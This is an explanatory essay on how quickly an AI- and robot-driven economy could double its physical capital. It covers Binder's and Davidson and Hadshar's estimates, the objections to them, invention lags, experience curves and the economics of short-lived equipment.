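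Construction delays slow growth because today's new machines come from the smaller economy of some time ago. If each machine builds *r* new ones a year and each new one takes τ (tau) years to start work, the growth rate satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*g*τ)

With *r* at 0.8 and no wear, the stock doubles in 10 months with no delay, 14 months with a half-year delay, and 22 months with a two-year delay. Long delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, doubling *r* raises growth by only about 43 percent. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average allows about a year for construction, because the last materials arrive shortly before the building opens.

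The method has a good record at a more modest task. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed it in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. This suggests that what industries need from one another changes little in five years. No economy has ever approached the maximum growth rate, though, and the accuracy of Leontief's projection doesn't show that one can.

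Even with capable robots, the present economy could not grow at that rate immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but 17 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. Energy is the slowest important industry to expand. If half of output went into investment and new capacity took six months to start operating, energy production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3 years.

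### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar figure a year earlier by a simpler method, comparing the value of factories with the value of what they make. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value had been new physical capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Paying for labor and waiting for construction would lengthen the doubling time, but running factories day and night would shorten it. They also expect AI management to speed this up two to four times, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

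They then asked how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that factories last for many years, and a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it because AI would do the design and management work for each robot, which they put at perhaps half of the cost. This again gives about a year.

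The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between factories and their output, which is a simpler version of the same method. They put less weight on the robot calculation. Their main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years." As a reality check, they point out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. But those industries could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

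### What could prevent it?

The most serious objection is that no robot can yet do everything a factory worker does. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he assumes that people have already done the research needed to create AI and robotic workers. His result therefore describes growth without further invention only after the very large invention of those workers.

Binder thinks control is most of what robots still lack. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Machine bodies can therefore do skilled work when a person guides them, but a $30,000 robot might wear out its gearboxes if it did such work around the clock.

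A higher price alone would not slow growth much. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing power, the doubling time with factories running around the clock would rise from 11 months to 18, not counting construction delays. Robots that could not do some jobs at all would be a bigger problem. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is optimistic if the remaining task needs rare skills or has to be done in a particular place. But a delay in developing capable robots would mainly postpone the start of the explosion, because engineers would not have to repeat that work with each doubling.

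Some growth might come before the robots. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could direct human workers through phones and sensors, making workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive. With twice as many people in manual work, physical output might rise about tenfold. Binder's figures suggest a much smaller gain. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he reports that a factory near the top of its industry gets roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average one. He attributes only about a third of the variation between factories to things AI could supply, such as better management.

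The Foundation for American Innovation objects on more theoretical grounds that accumulating machines eventually brings diminishing returns. If output rises in proportion to *K*^α, where *K* is the stock of machines, growth can continue at the same rate only if α is exactly 1. This is true, but the slowdown can be gradual. With α at 0.9, output per machine falls by 19 percent when the stock grows eightfold, and by half when it grows a thousandfold. The foundation also cites Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional one worth little to employers. Binder's economy would add machines and power stations along with the workers. It could not add land or ore, so these are the most likely sources of diminishing returns.

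The foundation also doubts that anyone would want so much output. It expects that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, profits would collapse, leaving useless assets like China's empty cities. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for over three doublings. Beyond that, growth might depend on rivalry between states or companies, or on wants that nobody has yet.

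Readers of Binder's series have suggested that one specialized industry, most likely advanced chipmaking, could lag behind the rest. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy would need, and that a larger industry could make up for long lead times. He also says he has not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader category. Input-output tables generally have this weakness because they record how many dollars of machinery an industry uses, but not whether only one company knows how to make a particular machine.

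These objections affect how likely rapid copying is more than whether it is possible. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, similarly commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

### How far can existing designs go?

An economy that kept copying 2017 methods would run short of oil first. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. The economy would then have to change its energy supply, but it could use existing designs. Excluding construction delays, its doubling time would be about 18 months with solar panels and batteries, or 17 with nuclear power, compared with 11 for the fossil-fuel economy. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

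Copper would become a problem later. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5 percent copper, and Binder expects that to fall to about 0.15 percent in an economy ten times as large. At around 0.1 percent, copper stops forming separate grains that a mill can pick out, so extraction would take far more energy. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger, so scarcer copper would also slow growth rather than stop it.

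Known methods could also speed up growth. Today's factories use expensive machinery to save on labor. If robot labor were cheap, it might be better to copy a steel mill from 1947, which used more workers but less equipment per ton of steel. In the third part of the series, Binder lets a computer choose among production methods from five years between 1947 and 2017. He also removes things that only human workers need, such as offices and driver's cabs. Together with cheaper equipment and better management, these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new invention. This range is less reliable than the original estimate because the older data describe some industries poorly.

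Binder expects technology to change within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would greatly outnumber human ones and would transform how factories work. His estimate is therefore best read as the rate at which industry could grow at first, before new designs arrive.

### What does an invention lag do to a growing economy?

While engineers develop a new design, industry can keep building the old one. If the invention lag is *L* years and output doubles every *T* years, then by the time the new design arrives, output has grown by a factor of

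2^(*L*/*T*)

| Invention lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 3 years | 8 | 2.8 | 1.11 |
| 5 years | 32 | 5.7 | 1.19 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 32 | 1.41 |

During a three-year lag, an economy that doubles every year therefore grows eightfold on the old design, while one that doubles every 20 years grows only about 11 percent. In the slow economy, most improvement has to come from new designs, so a late invention is a serious loss. In the fast one, people would have eight times as many machines by the time the invention arrived, although the machines' designers would consider them outdated.

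Fast growth also helps a finished design to spread. If all new capacity uses it and nobody retires the old equipment, the share of capacity that uses the new design after *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*)

If all added capacity uses a new design and no old equipment is replaced, the design makes up half of capacity after one doubling and seven-eighths after three. An invention that took three years to develop would make up half of capacity four years after someone proposed it if the economy doubled every year, and 23 years after if it doubled every 20 years. In practice, owners also replace old equipment with the new kind as it wears out. If a tenth wears out each year, the new design makes up half of capacity about four years after it was proposed in the fast economy and about eight years after in the slow one.

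So the same lag delays the fast economy less in calendar time but leaves it with more old equipment. Which of these matters depends on the invention. A better robot gearbox can go into new robots while the old ones keep working. A new communications standard or a much safer type of battery may be of little use until most equipment has it, in which case owners might want to scrap machines built over several doublings.

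A late invention can greatly reduce output even if growth never stops. Suppose a new design let each machine build copies twice as fast, so that output doubled every six months instead of every year. In three years, an economy with this design would grow 64-fold, while one still waiting for it would grow eightfold. The second economy would have only an eighth of the output it could have had, but its growth would still be extraordinary by present standards. This fits the weakest of the three meanings of "irrelevant," in which invention speeds up growth but growth doesn't have to wait for it.

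Growth would have to wait if the old designs ran out before the new ones were ready. Binder's timetable for the change from today's economy suggests how soon that might happen. On the figures above, energy production would take 6.6 years to grow fourfold, by which time cheap oil might be nearly gone. An advanced chip that takes 25 months to develop would be ready long before then, and so would a new solar cell, unless it needed several rounds of long outdoor tests. A new alloy that needed ten years of creep tests would not be ready in time, but that would matter only if the next stage of growth depended on it, and the known alternatives to oil don't require it.

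### Improvement that comes from production

In this arithmetic, the invention lag stays fixed while output grows. But a larger industry may also invent faster, and one reason is the experience curve, the observed fall in unit cost as cumulative production rises. If the cost halves every *n* doublings of production, then

cost = starting cost × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−1/*n*)

where *Q* is the number of units made so far and *Q*₀ is the number made at the start. Davidson and Hadshar collected values of *n* from other researchers' studies. The right-hand column shows the fall in cost that each value implies.

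| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

They found no trustworthy figure for *n*, the number of times the number of robots would double before their growth rate doubled, but think it is likely between one and five. Learning lowers the cost of making robots, and when that cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings would take ten years without learning, but about 5.8 years if *n* is 5, 4.4 years if it is 3, and 2 years if it is 1.

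The range may not hold in an industrial explosion. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* thinks a superintelligent AI would learn more from each unit and so need fewer doublings. Another doubts the figure for Moore's law, saying that chip costs usually fall by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of production, which would put *n* between two and three. The much lower figure probably includes the effects of decades of research that had little to do with the number of chips sold.

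The same doubt applies to every industry in the table. Production and research have usually risen together, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from making more units and how much came from the passage of time. If time mattered, a doubling squeezed into one year would cut costs less than past doublings did.

Fast growth also changes the kind of experience a company gains. When output doubles every year, half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old. Their makers would quickly learn to assemble robots more cheaply and prevent early breakdowns, but they would learn about slow wear no sooner than before. By the time the first signs of it appeared in three-year-old machines, seven-eighths of the robots built so far would be newer than those machines. An experience curve may therefore describe falling costs better than improving durability.

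### More test equipment

A growing industry can also build more of the equipment that inventors need. Davidson and Hadshar expect some kinds of technological progress to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because until then researchers will lack the physical facilities they need for experiments.

For example, a gearbox maker with 1,000 endurance rigs that each test one gearbox for 16 months gets 750 results a year. If the number of rigs grows with the economy, the company will have 8,000 rigs and get 6,000 results a year once the economy has doubled three times. It can then test far more unusual designs than before, or test the same design in many climates and under many loads. The robots that build the rigs could also build furnaces for new materials and pilot plants for new processes.

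Every test would still take 16 months, but the company would run more projects at once and have a better chance that at least one succeeded on the first try. More equipment therefore helps most where shortages cause the delay, as they did with the steel for Alloy 709.

### Equipment that need not last

Fast growth also gives owners a reason to buy shorter-lived equipment, and new designs can be much quicker to qualify when they don't have to last as long. If an economy doubled every year, its output would grow about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. By the tenth year, the machine's contribution would be too small to matter.

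To compare machines with different design lives, an owner discounts future output at the rate *r* that the money could earn elsewhere. The share of a 30-year machine's value that comes from its first *n* years is then

(1 − e^(−*rn*)) / (1 − e^(−30*r*))

At an interest rate of 5 percent, a durable machine's first three years provide about 18 percent of its value. If money invested in other machines doubles every year, those three years provide 87.5 percent. An owner would then prefer a machine that lasts only three years if it were more than 12.5 percent cheaper than the durable one.

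Tests would also be shorter. Under the threefold limit on extrapolation, a part with a 30-year design life needs ten years of creep data, but a part with a three-year design life needs only one. The economy would double during the one-year test, compared with growing a thousandfold during the ten-year test. Some of the hardest qualification problems would therefore become easier even without better models or faster test methods, because nobody would need to know how a part behaves in year 20.

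Binder's calculations include cheaper equipment, but most of the gain comes from buildings and vehicles. He estimates that cheaper equipment could raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 a year to slightly less than 0.85, which would cut the doubling time from 12 months to about 10. These figures are rough because they rely on an AI model's estimates of how far engineers could lighten each kind of equipment, which no measurements support.

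Solar power shows how large the effect could be for a single product. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes a solar power system built to last one year instead of the usual 25. Today's panels take about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, largely because most of their weight protects them for decades outdoors. The lighter system, including storage and a 1,000-kilometer power line, could produce the energy used to make it in about ten days. After allowing for factories and delays, Binder calculates that such a system could let the energy supply double in about 16 days.

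But this design relies on perovskite solar cells, which no company yet makes at large scale, so somebody would still have to develop the production process rather than copy an existing one. A one-year design life would at least make that easier, because perovskites tend to degrade outdoors and manufacturers have struggled to make them last.

Short lives suit equipment that is cheap to replace and does little harm when it breaks. Many structures don't fit this description. Making a foundation or a power line less durable would save little, because a foundation has to carry the full load of its building from the first day, and a power line needs enough metal for its current however soon the owner plans to replace it.

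Reactors and dams are the clearest exceptions. Most of a dam's cost is in making it hold back water at all, so one designed to last three years would cost nearly as much as one designed to last a century. Its owner also couldn't abandon it in the fourth year if people lived downstream. A reactor vessel stays radioactive after the reactor closes, and a crack in its second year could be as dangerous as one in its thirtieth. Dams and reactors also take years to build, so an economy that doubled every year might be many times larger before a new one produced any electricity. Such an economy would probably build solar panels and batteries instead, and leave the new reactor alloys for later.

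Growth must eventually slow on a finite planet, and companies would then once more want parts that last for decades. Engineers couldn't produce ten years of creep data on short notice, but the tests need little equipment, so they could run them from the start of the boom while factories kept building machines designed to last three years.
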